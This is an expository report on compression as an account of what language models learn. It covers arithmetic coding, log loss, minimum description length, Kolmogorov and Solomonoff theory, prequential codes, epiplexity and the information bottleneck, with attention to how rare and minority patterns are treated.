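# Compression as an account of what language models learn, and how it treats rare and dominant patterns

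## Code length, prediction and what a rare event costs

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Developers train it on a large collection of documents, the corpus, by adjusting its internal numbers (its parameters) until it predicts well what comes next. Information theory, the mathematical study of communication that Claude Shannon founded in 1948, treats this kind of prediction and data compression as one problem, because a good way of predicting a text can be used to store it in few bits, and the reverse is also true. Many researchers therefore describe what a language model learns as a compressed account of its corpus. Mathematically, this does not imply that a model keeps what is common and throws away what is rare, though people often read it that way. The number of bits needed to encode a rare event shows why.

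### Tokens, bits and entropy

Language models work on tokens, which are short strings of characters. *A path to natural language through tokenisation and transformers* (Berman and Stapleton, 2026) describes byte-pair encoding, the most widespread way of choosing them. It starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the adjacent pair that occurs most often, so frequent words become single tokens and unusual words stay in several pieces. Llama 2 and Chinchilla each have a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so at every position each model produces 32,000 probabilities, one for each token that could come next, and they add up to one.

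These predictions are measured in bits. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, Shannon (1948) took the word from the statistician J. W. Tukey and used it for the amount of information that a device with two stable positions can store. N such devices have 2^N possible states, so they can identify one of 2^N equally likely messages. Picking one of 32,000 equally likely tokens therefore takes log₂(32,000), or about 15 bits, which is what a model that had learned nothing about language would need for each token.

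Real text is far from equally likely, and a code can exploit this. Shannon's own illustration was the telegraph, where the commonest English letter, E, is a single dot while Q, X and Z take longer sequences. There is a limit to how far one can push the trick, because short codewords are scarce. If a receiver is to know where each codeword stops, no codeword may be the beginning of another. A codeword of length ℓ therefore uses up a share 2^−ℓ of all possible bit strings, and the shares cannot add up to more than one. The best way to spend this budget is to give each event a share equal to its probability p. Setting 2^−ℓ = p gives

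ℓ = log₂(1/p).

Encoding an event with probability one half takes one bit, a one-in-a-thousand event takes about ten bits, and a one-in-a-million event takes about twenty. Code length therefore grows slowly as events become rarer.

The average of these costs, with each event weighted by how often it occurs, is the entropy of the source:

H(P) = Σ P(x) log₂(1/P(x)).

A fair coin has an entropy of one bit per toss, and a coin that lands heads 95% of the time has an entropy of about 0.29 bits. A lossless code lets the receiver recover every message exactly. Shannon's source coding theorem states that no lossless code has an average length below the entropy, and that some codes come very close to it.

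### Arithmetic coding

A code length can be 0.29 bits, but nobody can send a fraction of a bit. Arithmetic coding, a method from the 1970s, solves this problem by encoding a whole message as one number between 0 and 1, so that the fractions can accumulate. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the method with an alphabet of three letters, A, I and X, and a small model that predicts each letter from those before it. The first two letters of its example, "AI", are enough to show every step.

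1. The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it in proportion to the model's predictions for the first letter. A has probability 0.45, I has 0.30 and X has 0.25, so A gets the stretch from 0 to 0.45. The first letter is A, and the encoder keeps that stretch.
2. It then divides the stretch by the model's predictions for a letter that follows A: 0.2 for another A, 0.6 for I, 0.2 for X. The part belonging to I runs from 0.09 to 0.36. The encoder keeps that part.
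3. To turn the interval into bits, it halves the line from 0 to 1 again and again, writing 0 for a lower half and 1 for an upper half, until it reaches a piece that lies wholly inside the interval. The bits 001 mark the piece from 0.125 to 0.25, which fits. The code for "AI" is 001.

The receiver uses the same model to reverse the procedure. The number 0.125 falls in the stretch for A, so the first letter is A. Within that stretch, it falls in the part for I, so the second letter is I. The sender either transmits the message's length separately or ends the message with a special symbol, so that the receiver can tell when to stop.

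Each letter multiplied the interval's width by its probability, so the final width is 0.45 × 0.6 = 0.27. A narrower interval takes more bits to specify. The ideal code length is log₂(1/0.27), about 1.89 bits, of which A contributes 1.15 and I contributes 0.74. The actual code took three bits because none of the line's four quarters fit inside the interval. Rounding adds less than two bits to a whole message of any length, so in a document of several thousand tokens, each token effectively takes log₂(1/p) bits. Delétang and colleagues encode the full string "AIXI", which ends in an interval from 0.322 to 0.341 and takes seven bits, compared with 32 in ordinary text storage.

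The same procedure works with larger models. Replacing the three letters with 32,000 tokens and the toy predictions with those of a neural network produces a working file compressor. A compressor such as gzip can also serve as a predictor if each possible continuation is given a probability that halves with every extra bit the compressor needs to encode it. Delétang and colleagues generated text from gzip in this way, though the output was mostly gibberish.

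### Log loss and redundancy

In practice, the probabilities that set the code lengths are a model's estimates, Q, while the text comes from a source whose true probabilities, P, are unknown. Encoding a token takes log₂(1/Q) bits, and the average over real text is the log loss, also called cross-entropy. Developers minimise this average when they train a language model to predict text. They don't need to run an arithmetic coder during training, because adding up log₂(1/Q) for the tokens that actually came next gives approximately the length of the compressed file. Training software usually works with natural logarithms, which only changes the unit (one natural unit is about 1.44 bits). The sum leaves out the bits required to send the model itself, which the receiver also needs. Two-part and prequential codes count those bits in different ways.

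Log loss splits into two parts. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression*, write the split as

log loss = H(P) + D(P‖Q), where D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂(P(x)/Q(x)).

The entropy H(P) is a floor that no model can get under, because writers really do make choices that the preceding text leaves open. The remainder, D(P‖Q), is the redundancy: the bits a model spends because its probabilities differ from the true ones. Statisticians know it as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between source and model. It is never negative, and it is zero only when Q equals P everywhere. (The older literature uses the word differently. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), redundancy is the amount of constraint that statistical structure places on a language, such as the tendency of H to follow T.)

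A model's log loss on a set of documents is easy to compute, but nobody can tell how much of that loss is avoidable, because the entropy of human writing is unknown.

### Lossless and lossy compression

Shannon described the task of communication as reproducing a message "either exactly or approximately", and compression can do either. A lossless compressor, such as the one used for zip files, gives back every character. A lossy compressor, such as the JPEG format for photographs, gives back something similar and drops the detail that its designers expected people not to miss. People who complain that AI "compresses away" unusual opinions or words have lossy compression in mind.

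Log loss, however, is the length of a lossless code. An arithmetic coder with a bad model still reproduces the original text exactly, provided the model gives no possible token a probability of zero. Bad predictions make the compressed file longer but never remove a rare word, because the coder uses more bits to encode words the model gave a low probability.

When a language model generates text, there is no compressed file to supply those bits. An arithmetic decoder fed random bits instead of an encoded message still produces text, and each continuation appears about as often as the model's probabilities dictate. This is ordinary sampling from the model. Rare continuations appear at their true rate where the model's probabilities match the source, but a continuation the model underestimates appears too seldom, and nothing in the procedure corrects the error. A language model can therefore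 be part of a lossless compressor and still generate text in which rare patterns are underrepresented.

### Two kinds of rarity

Rare things make up a good deal of any corpus. According to Zipf's law, the frequency of a word is inversely proportional to its rank in the list of words ordered by frequency:

f(r) = f(1)/r.

The second most common word occurs half as often as the most common, the third a third as often, and so on. This is called Zipf's law, after the linguist George Kingsley Zipf, although the French stenographer Jean-Baptiste Estoup published it earlier. Berman and Stapleton found that tokens also come to follow it as byte-pair encoding merges more pairs.

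In a vocabulary of 100,000 words that obeyed the law exactly, the most common word would make up about 8% of all running text and the top hundred words about 43%. The rare words would form a long tail, which means very many items that each occur rarely but together take a large share. According to *LongTail-Swap* (Algayres, Saint-James and colleagues, 2025), linguists loosely count a word as part of the long tail when it occurs fewer than ten times per million words. About 92,000 of the 100,000 words in this vocabulary would fall below that line, and together they would make up about a fifth of the text.

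Real text follows Zipf's law only roughly. The most common words occur more often than the formula predicts, and the frequencies of very rare words fall much more steeply, with an exponent above two instead of one, as *Zipf's, Heaps' and Taylor's Laws are Determined by the Expansion into the Adjacent Possible* reports. Both departures shrink the tail, so the estimate of a fifth is probably too high for a vocabulary of that size. In *Large-Scale Analysis of Zipf's Law in English Texts*, Moreno-Sánchez, Font-Clos and Corral (2016) tested three versions of the law on more than 30,000 books, and one version fitted more than 40% of the books over the whole range of frequencies. That is impressive for such a simple formula, but too low for the law to be called universal. Pan and colleagues assume a similar pattern for facts, in which a few appear very often and a great many appear only once or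 twice.

A word can be rare in the corpus as a whole without being the less common choice in a given context, and the reverse is also true. "Ouagadougou" is rare in English text, but after the letters "Ouagad" the rest of the word is almost certain and takes almost no bits to encode. "Whilst" may occur half a million times in a large corpus, which is more than enough to learn how to use it, and still be less likely than "while" in nearly every sentence where either would do. In this report, a minority pattern is the less frequent of several alternatives that occur in the same kind of context, such as a dialect form, a less common opinion or an unusual answer to a common question.

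A model can fail on rare items and minority alternatives for different reasons. An item rare in the corpus gives the model few examples to learn from, and *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) found that models learn rare tokens later in training. A minority alternative can have plenty of examples but compete with a much more common pattern. Some patterns have both problems, such as a dissenting view on an obscure subject.

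### What it costs to understate a minority

Suppose that writers in some context use only "while" or "whilst", and that they use "whilst" 5% of the time. The figures are invented, but the same arithmetic applies to any pair of alternatives. The table gives the code length in bits for models that assign "whilst" different probabilities.

| Model's probability for "whilst" | Cost when "whilst" occurs | Cost when "while" occurs | Average cost | Redundancy |
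|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.32 | 0.152 | 0.310 | 0.024 |
| 5% (true share) | 4.32 | 0.074 | 0.286 | 0 |
| 4% | 4.64 | 0.059 | 0.288 | 0.002 |
| 1% | 6.64 | 0.014 | 0.346 | 0.060 |
| 0.1% | 9.97 | 0.001 | 0.500 | 0.213 |

For the model that says 1%, the redundancy is

0.95 log₂(0.95/0.99) + 0.05 log₂(0.05/0.01) ≈ 0.06 bits per occurrence of the context.

In a hundred occurrences, the five cases of "whilst" each take 2.32 bits more than they need to, about 11.6 bits in all. The 95 cases of "while" each take slightly fewer bits, which saves about 5.7 bits in total. The net waste is about 6 bits.

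The average code length is shortest when the model gives "whilst" its true share of 5%. If the model assigns it probability q, the average is 0.05 log₂(1/q) + 0.95 log₂(1/(1 − q)) bits, which has its minimum at q = 0.05. Shifting probability from there towards either word makes the file longer. Unlike log loss, a score based on how often the model's single best guess is right would favour always guessing "while", which is right 95% of the time. The model would lose nothing under that score by giving "whilst" zero probability.

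But the penalty for getting the share wrong is small. A model that cuts "whilst" to a fifth of its true rate wastes 0.06 bits each time the context occurs, and one that is off by one percentage point wastes 0.002. If the context occurs once in 10,000 tokens, the fivefold understatement adds only 0.000006 bits per token to the log loss. A model would gain just as much by saving 0.00012 bits on a choice that occurs once in every 20 tokens. It could make both improvements with unlimited parameters and training, but when these are limited, many other improvements reduce the loss more than correcting the minority form does. Two models whose log losses agree to four decimal places can therefore differ by a factor of five in how often they write "whilst".

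## What it means to say that training is compression

Log loss is a code length, so training a language model to lower it is undisputedly compression in a narrow sense. People who describe training as compression usually also mean that a model able to encode its corpus in few bits must have learned the corpus's regularities, from grammar to facts about the world. Getting from the narrow claim to the broad one takes four steps.

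1. Minimising log loss minimises the length of the encoded data.
2. The shortest total description of a dataset, counting both the model and the data encoded with its help, captures the dataset's regularities.
3. Trained networks come near such a description.
4. So what trained networks learn is the regularities of their data.

Log loss provably equals code length. Other theorems link the shortest descriptions of data to its regularities, but they concern an ideal that no computer can reach. Most of the disagreement is about whether trained networks come near that ideal, which is an empirical question.

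### Four versions of the claim

The oldest version of this idea is the minimum description length (MDL) principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in statistics in 1978. It holds that the shortest description of a dataset provides the best explanation of it (Grünwald and Roos, 2019, *Minimum Description Length Revisited*). MDL is a rule for choosing between statistical models, and by itself it implies nothing about neural networks.

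The computer scientist Marcus Hutter links compression to intelligence. He funds a prize for compressing one gigabyte of Wikipedia text without loss. The contest's home page, *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*, lists the record as about 110 megabytes. The size of an entry includes the decompression program, so nobody can win by hiding the text inside the program.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, brought the idea to a wide audience in a 2023 talk, which *On Ilya Sutskever's "A Theory of Unsupervised Learning"* transcribes. He argued that a good compressor given two datasets, X and Y, in one file will use patterns in X to shorten Y. The joint file is therefore shorter than the two datasets compressed separately, and the difference measures the structure they share. If X is a large amount of unlabelled text and Y is the task one cares about, compressing X well should help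 with Y. Sutskever suggested that stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts a network's parameters step by step to reduce its loss, amounts to a search over small programs, and that larger networks come closer to the best possible compressor. He also granted that one can explain GPT models without mentioning compression, as learning which text tends to follow which.

Wan and Mei (2025) make the boldest version of the claim that training is compression. In *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, they argue that minimising log loss approximates an ideal method of prediction that Ray Solomonoff devised in the 1960s.

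### The two-part code

A two-part code includes the bits needed to send the model, which log loss leaves out. The sender transmits a model H and then the data x, encoded with the model's help. The total length is

L(x) = min over H of [ L(H) + log₂(1/P(x|H)) ],

where L(H) is the number of bits that specify the model. The MDL principle selects the model with the smallest sum.

In *Human Knowledge Compression Contest*, the contest's list of questions and answers, Hutter explains what goes wrong if L(H) is left out. A model that gives the corpus probability one, and every other text probability zero, encodes the corpus in no bits. But the model itself contains the whole corpus, so sending it saves nothing. At the other extreme, a model that treats all strings as equally likely takes almost no bits to specify but leaves the data at full length. The best model is between these extremes, at the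 point where adding a bit to the model would no longer save more than a bit of data.

An ideal compressor keeps a rare pattern at its true frequency only when there is enough data for the bits saved to exceed the bits needed to describe the pattern. In the earlier example, a model that gave "whilst" a probability of 1% instead of 5% wasted 0.06 bits each time the context occurred. If correcting that probability takes 20 more bits of model, the correction shortens the total description only if the context occurs more than about 330 times. In a smaller corpus, the shortest description keeps the wrong probability. The code is still lossless, but text sampled from the model would contain "whilst" too rarely.

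Because there are few short descriptions, a short one that fits the data is unlikely to fit by luck. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) gives a standard form of the argument. At most 2^k predictors can have descriptions of k bits or fewer. A predictor that is wrong in more than a fraction ε of cases has a probability below (1 − ε)^n of getting n independent examples all right, and this bound shrinks exponentially with n. Once n reaches a modest multiple of k/ε, probably none of the bad predictors with short descriptions fits all the examples. For descriptions of up to 1,000 bits and an error rate above 1%, about 70,000 examples are enough to be 99% confident of this.

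The argument applies only when some short rule fits every example, and no such rule exists for text. It also limits only the average error, so a predictor can meet the 1% standard while always failing on a pattern that makes up half a percent of the cases.

### The ideal compressor

The MDL principle needs some fixed way of describing models, and the most general choice is to allow any computer program. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x is the length of the shortest program that prints it:

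K(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x }.

Here U is a universal computer, one that can run any program, and |p| is the length of the program p in bits. In Hutter's example, a thousand decimals of π look random to anyone who doesn't recognise them, yet a short program prints them all and predicts the next one. Switching to a different programming language changes K by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates between the two languages. Most strings have no short program, because there are far more strings than short programs. Fewer than one string in a thousand can be shortened by ten bits or more.

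K(x) is a single number, and Andrey Kolmogorov later proposed a whole curve, the structure function:

h_x(α) = min { log₂(1/P(x)) : K(P) ≤ α }.

The Kolmogorov structure function gives the length of the shortest encoding of the data that any model can achieve if the model's own description takes at most α bits. When α is small, only the most widespread regularities fit into the model. As α grows, rarer ones fit too, and the encoding gets shorter. Once the model contains all the structure in the data, another bit of model can only memorise noise, which shortens the encoding by one bit and leaves the combined length of the model and the encoded data unchanged. Pan and colleagues treat the function as a theoretical limit on how fast log loss can fall as language models grow, and use it to motivate their Syntax-Knowledge model of how text arises.

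The structure function also gives the strongest support for the idea that short descriptions capture regularities. Vereshchagin and Vitányi proved in *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection* that, at every level of complexity, minimising the two-part code selects the models that fit best, meaning that the data look like a typical product of the model. This holds for each individual dataset, not just on average. According to Grünwald and Vitányi in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, it holds even if none of the models considered is the process that produced the data. A procedure can find shorter and shorter codes that approach the shortest one, but no procedure can give a steadily improving estimate of the fit.

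Solomonoff's method uses all programs instead of only the shortest. It gives each string the weight

M(x) = Σ 2^−|p|, adding over all programs p whose output begins with x,

and predicts a continuation y with M(y|x) = M(xy)/M(x). Every additional bit halves a program's weight, so short programs dominate. The weights of the possible next symbols can add up to less than one, because some programs print x and then nothing more. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) therefore calls M a semimeasure instead of a probability.

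Suppose the data come from a source μ that a computer could simulate. A program for μ contributes to the sum, so M(x) is at least about 2^−K(μ) times μ(x). Taking logarithms shows that Solomonoff's predictor needs at most about K(μ) bits more than the true source would, however long the text is. The redundancy per symbol therefore goes to zero as the corpus grows. The predictor would eventually give "whilst" its true probability in any context that keeps recurring, so ideal compression does not in itself remove rare patterns.

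### Whether training approaches the ideal

Nobody can compute K(x) in general, because finding the shortest program would require knowing which candidates eventually stop running, and no general method can decide that. Defenders of the thesis reply that K is still a useful ideal. Any working compressor gives an upper limit on K, a better compressor brings that limit down, and gradient descent can search among programs of limited size and running time.

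That reply is fair, but an upper limit leaves the distance to the shortest description unknown. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) cite Gregory Chaitin's theorem that in any formal system, no proof can establish that a particular string's complexity exceeds some constant, often no more than a few thousand. So a record-low log loss shows that one description is shorter than its rivals, but nobody can prove how close it is to the shortest.

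Wan and Mei try to close the gap by using a trained language model to build a family of programs that print x. Each program contains x in arithmetic code, the number of decoding steps, and a random seed that determines what the model writes afterwards. The weights of these programs add up to M̄(x), which cannot exceed M(x) because it covers only some of the programs in Solomonoff's sum. A lower log loss means shorter codes, so M̄(x) rises. The predictions from M̄ match the model's next-token probabilities, apart from a factor that is the same for every token and cancels out.

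Wan and Mei build the trained weights into the universal computer, so the programs don't have to include them. Changing computers then changes program lengths by a constant the size of the model. A constant is harmless in theory, but this one is large. Seven billion parameters of 16 bits each occupy 14 gigabytes, fourteen times the uncompressed Wikipedia file in Hutter's contest. The same method would let one build the corpus itself into the computer and print it with a program a few bits long.

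Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, object on other grounds. Log loss reaches its minimum when the model matches the distribution of its training text, and the formula doesn't weight programs by 2^−|p|. M̄(x) can also rise without coming close to M(x), because programs outside the family may hold most of the weight. They note that a later paper by Wan and Mei states as an assumption that the two are close. Zenil and colleagues accept that a network could learn something like Solomonoff prediction, but deny that a low log loss is enough to show it.

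They also tested 26 language models, with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters, on predicting sequences of digits produced by computer programs. The test relies on the fact that a mixture that gives a tenth of its weight to a simple code never uses over log₂(10), or 3.32, bits more than that code in total. The simple code here estimated each digit's probability from how often the digit had already occurred. After 24 symbols, the best language model had used 4.5 bits more than this code, the median model 36.5 more and the worst 128 more.

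The weight of one tenth is a choice, and a mixture that gave the counting code less weight could fall further behind. Over 256 symbols, three of the models levelled off at 7 to 13 bits behind, which would fit a weight between 1 in 128 and 1 in 8,192. Others kept falling further behind, which no fixed weight would allow. The task is a strange one for models that learned from human text, so the result is much stronger evidence against the claim that they approximate universal prediction than against the claim that they compress text well.

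### Counting the parameters

Ordinary training does not count the parameters. The sum of the log losses is only the second part of a two-part code, the data encoded using the model. The first part describes the model itself, so a developer can double the size of a network without adding anything to the sum. Sutskever acknowledged in his talk that a full account has to include the parameters. But if every stored weight is counted, large networks seem to compress very badly, and Hutter recommends not sending the weights at all.

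A prequential code makes this possible. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, trace it to the statistician A. P. Dawid and to Rissanen. Sender and receiver start with identical untrained networks and the same training procedure, all of which take little space to describe. The sender encodes the first batch of data with the untrained network. The receiver decodes it, and both then train on it, which leaves them with identical networks again. The sender encodes the second batch with the updated network, and so on:

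L_preq = Σ log₂(1/P_{i−1}(z_i)),

where z_i is the i-th batch and P_{i−1} is the network trained on all the batches before it. If every batch is new, this total is the area under the training loss curve. At the end the receiver has both the data and the trained network, although nobody has sent a single weight.

Suppose that four batches of 1,000 tokens each take 15, 8, 5 and 4 bits per token, for a total of 32,000 bits. If the final network could encode the same batches at 3.5 bits per token, it would need 14,000 bits. The remaining 18,000 bits are an estimate of the final network's description length. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) explains that this estimate is the area between the loss curve and the final loss.

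*The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) reports using a prequential code to compress the labels of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, to 4,100 bits, about 2% of what they would take without a model. The network classified 99.5% of the test images correctly. A large network can therefore be part of a short description if we count the bits needed to reproduce it rather than to store it.

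This shows that trained networks can have short descriptions, but gradient descent lowers the current loss without measuring description length. The pressure towards short descriptions has to come from elsewhere, and fixed capacity is one possible source. A model with a billion 16-bit parameters occupies two gigabytes, while a trillion tokens of text occupy several terabytes, so the model cannot store its corpus word for word. The amount of data also limits description length, because anyone with the data and the training program can reproduce the network. Its shortest description therefore cannot be much longer than those two together, however many parameters it has. When every batch is new, memorising earlier batches helps only to the extent that their contents recur.

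None of this explains why a network large enough to memorise its training data would learn a simple rule instead. That depends on the optimiser's bias, meaning which of the many parameter settings that fit the data training tends to reach. In *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues studied grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and then suddenly begins to answer new ones correctly. They estimated each network's complexity by compressing it. With regularisation, an added pressure towards simpler solutions, complexity rose during memorisation and fell as the network began to generalise. Without regularisation, complexity rose and stayed high despite low training loss, and the network never generalised.

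### Prequential regret and generalisation

If short descriptions do capture regularities, networks with shorter descriptions should do better on new data. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, tested this with a quantity they call prequential regret:

R = L_preq − L̂,

where L̂ is the code length of the training data under the final network. In the example with four batches, R is the 18,000 bits. Blier and Ollivier had argued informally that the prequential code must contain a description of the network, since the receiver ends up with one. Yang and colleagues proved a version of this. They consider a network that learns to assign labels y to inputs x, where sender and receiver both have the inputs already. If training involves no randomness, then

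E[R] ≥ H(θ | x).

The right-hand side is the entropy of the trained parameters θ when the inputs are fixed and the labels vary. It is the average number of bits needed to specify the parameters to someone who knows how likely the training procedure is to produce each possible network. The average regret is therefore at least this description length. Yang and colleagues use this result to derive a limit on the errors the network makes on a fixed test set, and also connect it with the information bottleneck, a theory of which information a network's internal representations keep.

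The proof requires the network to give its training labels at least as high a probability as one could give them by inferring them from the trained parameters. This condition should hold when the network fits its labels almost perfectly and many different labellings would have led to the same parameters. It fails when the network fits badly, or when it memorises so strongly that one could practically read the labels off the parameters. Nobody can check the condition directly in a deep network.

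Yang and colleagues trained 540 networks on CIFAR-10 and 99 on CIFAR-100, two standard sets of small images with ten and a hundred classes. All were ResNets, a common design for image recognition, with varying depth, batch size and regularisation. They measured the generalisation gap, the difference between a network's performance on its training images and on new ones. On CIFAR-10 the correlation between regret and this gap was 0.92, whether they measured the gap in log loss or in classification errors. For an existing estimate of the information in the weights, the correlations were 0.25 and 0.08. The correlations between regret and the gap on CIFAR-100 also exceeded 0.9, though three networks that had barely learned their training set had negative regret, and a description length cannot be negative.

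These correlations are less surprising than they look, because regret is a kind of generalisation gap, measured during training instead of at the end. The prequential code scores each block of images before the network trains on it, so it tests the network on new data, while L̂ is the loss on data the network has already seen. Regret is a practical gauge that needs no separate test set, but the correlations are weak evidence that short descriptions make networks generalise.

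The networks were also all image classifiers. An image usually has one right label, so a classifier can fit its training set almost perfectly, but a language model in ordinary pretraining cannot, because the same text can continue in many ways. Yang and colleagues have not tested transformers (the usual architecture of language models) or text, and they point out that the assumption of a near-perfect fit is harder to justify for large-scale pretraining.

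### Structure, noise and limited computation

A file of random digits has nearly the highest Kolmogorov complexity possible for its length, and there is nothing to learn from it. A corpus takes many bits partly because language has rich structure and partly because writers make arbitrary choices, and the total code length lumps the two together. Finzi and colleagues propose a measure called epiplexity, short for epistemic complexity, to separate them. They consider every program P that can sample data and compute their probabilities within a time limit T, and choose the one with the shortest two-part code:

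P* = argmin { |P| + E[log₂(1/P(X))] }.

The length of this program is the epiplexity, S_T(X) = |P*|. The expected number of further bits needed to encode the data using the program is the time-bounded entropy, H_T(X) = E[log₂(1/P*(X))]. Random digits have almost no epiplexity but high time-bounded entropy, while an endless repetition of 01 has very little of either.

The time limit greatly affects how much information a sequence is measured to contain. For example, a pseudorandom generator stretches a short seed of k bits into a long sequence of n bits that looks random. The sequence's Shannon entropy is only k bits, because the seed determines the whole sequence. But no program that runs in reasonable time can exploit this without the seed. Finzi and colleagues prove that for such programs the time-bounded entropy is close to n bits and the epiplexity is very small. They then use the time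 limit to resolve three apparent paradoxes.

Finzi and colleagues argue that, for anyone with limited computing power, having the rules of a game is very different from having the results of playing it millions of times. Classical theory misses this difference because it holds that running a known program on known data adds at most a constant amount of information. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind system, reached superhuman strength at chess from the rules alone. Finzi and colleagues also trained language models to predict, 48 steps ahead, the state of cellular automata, which are rows of cells that a fixed rule updates repeatedly. The models quickly learned to predict the result under one rule and made no progress under another. Under a third, the loss kept falling slowly as they found more structure. The three rules are equally short, but only the third produced data with high epiplexity.

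**The order of the data barely affects its Kolmogorov complexity, but it can affect what a network learns.** The Kolmogorov complexity of X followed by Y is essentially the same as that of Y followed by X. A commenter in *Does compression research have any analogue of training behavior in ML research?* recalls someone in Sutskever's audience objecting that order does matter when training a network. Finzi and colleagues trained models on chess games with either the moves or the final position first. With the position first, the games were harder to predict and had higher epiplexity. The models trained that way were later clearly better at judging which side had the better position, and about equally good at chess puzzles.

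A model trained on log loss can at best match the distribution of its data, but doing so may require inferences that the process that produced the data never had to make. In Sutskever's example of a murder mystery, the author can choose the murderer first, but a model predicting the name has to work it out from the clues. Finzi and colleagues built a simple version in which a program generates sequences from a table of probabilities and hides part of the table. To predict well, a model must infer the hidden part from the sequence so far, which the generating program never needs to do. Their models reached the loss achievable with this strategy.

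Limited computation also affects which regularities a network learns. In another experiment with cellular automata, the shortest description was the rule, applied step by step. Models with too little computing power to do this instead learned a growing set of approximate patterns, which took more bits to describe than the rule. Above a certain compute budget, models that worked through the intermediate steps did better, and the epiplexity dropped abruptly. So a trained network can learn real regularities that differ from those in the shortest description.

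Epiplexity is difficult to measure because nobody can search through all programs. Finzi and colleagues search only neural networks and estimate a network's description length from the area between its loss curve and its final loss, the same quantity as Yang and colleagues' regret. They acknowledge that this estimate is not rigorous, because the difference between two upper limits is not itself an upper limit. Requential coding is slower but gives an explicit code for the network. Of three datasets measured with that method, web text had the highest epiplexity, followed by chess games and then small images. Over 99% of the information in the images counted as random, and even in web text, structure made up only a tiny fraction of the total.

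That fraction shrinks as a dataset grows. If the loss after D tokens exceeds its floor by (D₀/D)^β, where D₀ and β are constants, the area above the final loss is

β/(1 − β) · D₀^β · D^(1−β).

With β = 0.3, for example, ten times as much data yields about five times as much structure, while the unavoidable noise grows tenfold.

Whether a pattern counts as noise therefore depends on how much data and computation a model has. A writer's choice between "while" and "whilst" may depend on where they grew up, which a model could in principle infer from other clues in the text. If learning to infer it takes more data or computation than the model has, each "whilst" counts towards the time-bounded entropy. The model can then do no better than treat the choice as random and predict "whilst" at its average rate across all writers, which is too low for those who use it and too high for the rest.

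## What internal representations keep and discard

*Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) describes the training of a language model as lossy compression. This is compatible with log loss being the length of a lossless code, because that code is for the corpus, while the paper is about what happens to a text inside the network as the model reads it. Each layer turns every token into a vector, a list of often several thousand numbers, which also carries information from earlier tokens. These vectors are the model's internal representations, and the network predicts the next token from the last of them. A detail of the text that the vectors don't carry cannot affect the prediction. Losing such a detail makes the lossless code longer wherever the detail would have improved the prediction.

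### The bottleneck objective

Mutual information is the number of bits that one variable reveals, on average, about another. For an input X and its representation Z,

I(X;Z) = H(X) − H(X|Z),

where H(X|Z) is the uncertainty about X that remains for someone who knows Z. In Shannon's theory of lossy compression, this quantity is the rate, the number of bits the representation keeps about its source. The distortion is the error that the missing bits cause. For a JPEG it might be the visible difference between two pictures.

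Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek proposed the information bottleneck around 2000 for cases where the purpose of a representation is to predict something else, Y. The best representation minimises

I(X;Z) − β I(Y;Z).

The first term penalises every bit that Z keeps about the input, the second rewards every bit that helps to predict Y, and β sets their relative weight. *Reasoning as Compression* (2026) notes that this is lossy compression with distortion measured by log loss. The distortion is the average extra log loss from predicting Y from Z instead of from the full input.

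For example, take four equally likely inputs, two of which always lead to "yes" and two to "no". A representation that copies the input keeps two bits, but only one of them helps with the prediction, so it scores 2 − β. Merging the inputs that lead to the same answer keeps only the useful bit and scores 1 − β, which is lower, and therefore better, for any β. A representation that is the same for all four inputs scores 0, which is the lowest of the three scores when β is below one. *Learnability for the Information Bottleneck* shows that a badly chosen β can prevent learning in this way.

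### Fitting, compression and the early objections

*Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle* (Tishby and Zaslavsky, 2015) applied that principle to neural networks. The theory predicts that representations first gain information about the output, in a fitting phase, and then lose information about the input that doesn't help with the prediction, in a longer compression phase. *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks* (Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby, 2017) reported both phases in a small network and suggested that compression is why networks do well on new data.

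In *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018) repeated the experiment. The network sorts 4,096 possible inputs into two classes, and its neurons use the tanh function, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. To estimate mutual information, the researchers divided that range into 30 bins and recorded which bin each neuron's output fell into. They found both phases with tanh, but the compression phase disappeared when they replaced it with ReLU, a more common function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

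At the start of training, the weights are small and a tanh neuron's outputs spread over many bins. As the weights grow, most outputs end up close to −1 or 1, so they fall into two bins and the neuron appears to carry only about one bit. ReLU has no upper limit where outputs can accumulate. Saxe and colleagues also found that compression and generalisation could each occur without the other. As the theory predicted, networks did lose information about parts of the input that were irrelevant to the task, but this happened during fitting instead of in a later phase.

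*Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) showed that a tanh network with fixed weights almost always gives 4,096 different inputs 4,096 different vectors, even if some differ only slightly. The vectors therefore identify the input completely, and the true mutual information stays at 12 bits throughout training. The bins had instead measured clustering, as the vectors for inputs of the same class moved so close together that they shared a bin. When Goldfeld and colleagues added a little random noise to each neuron, the true mutual information could change, and it tracked this clustering.

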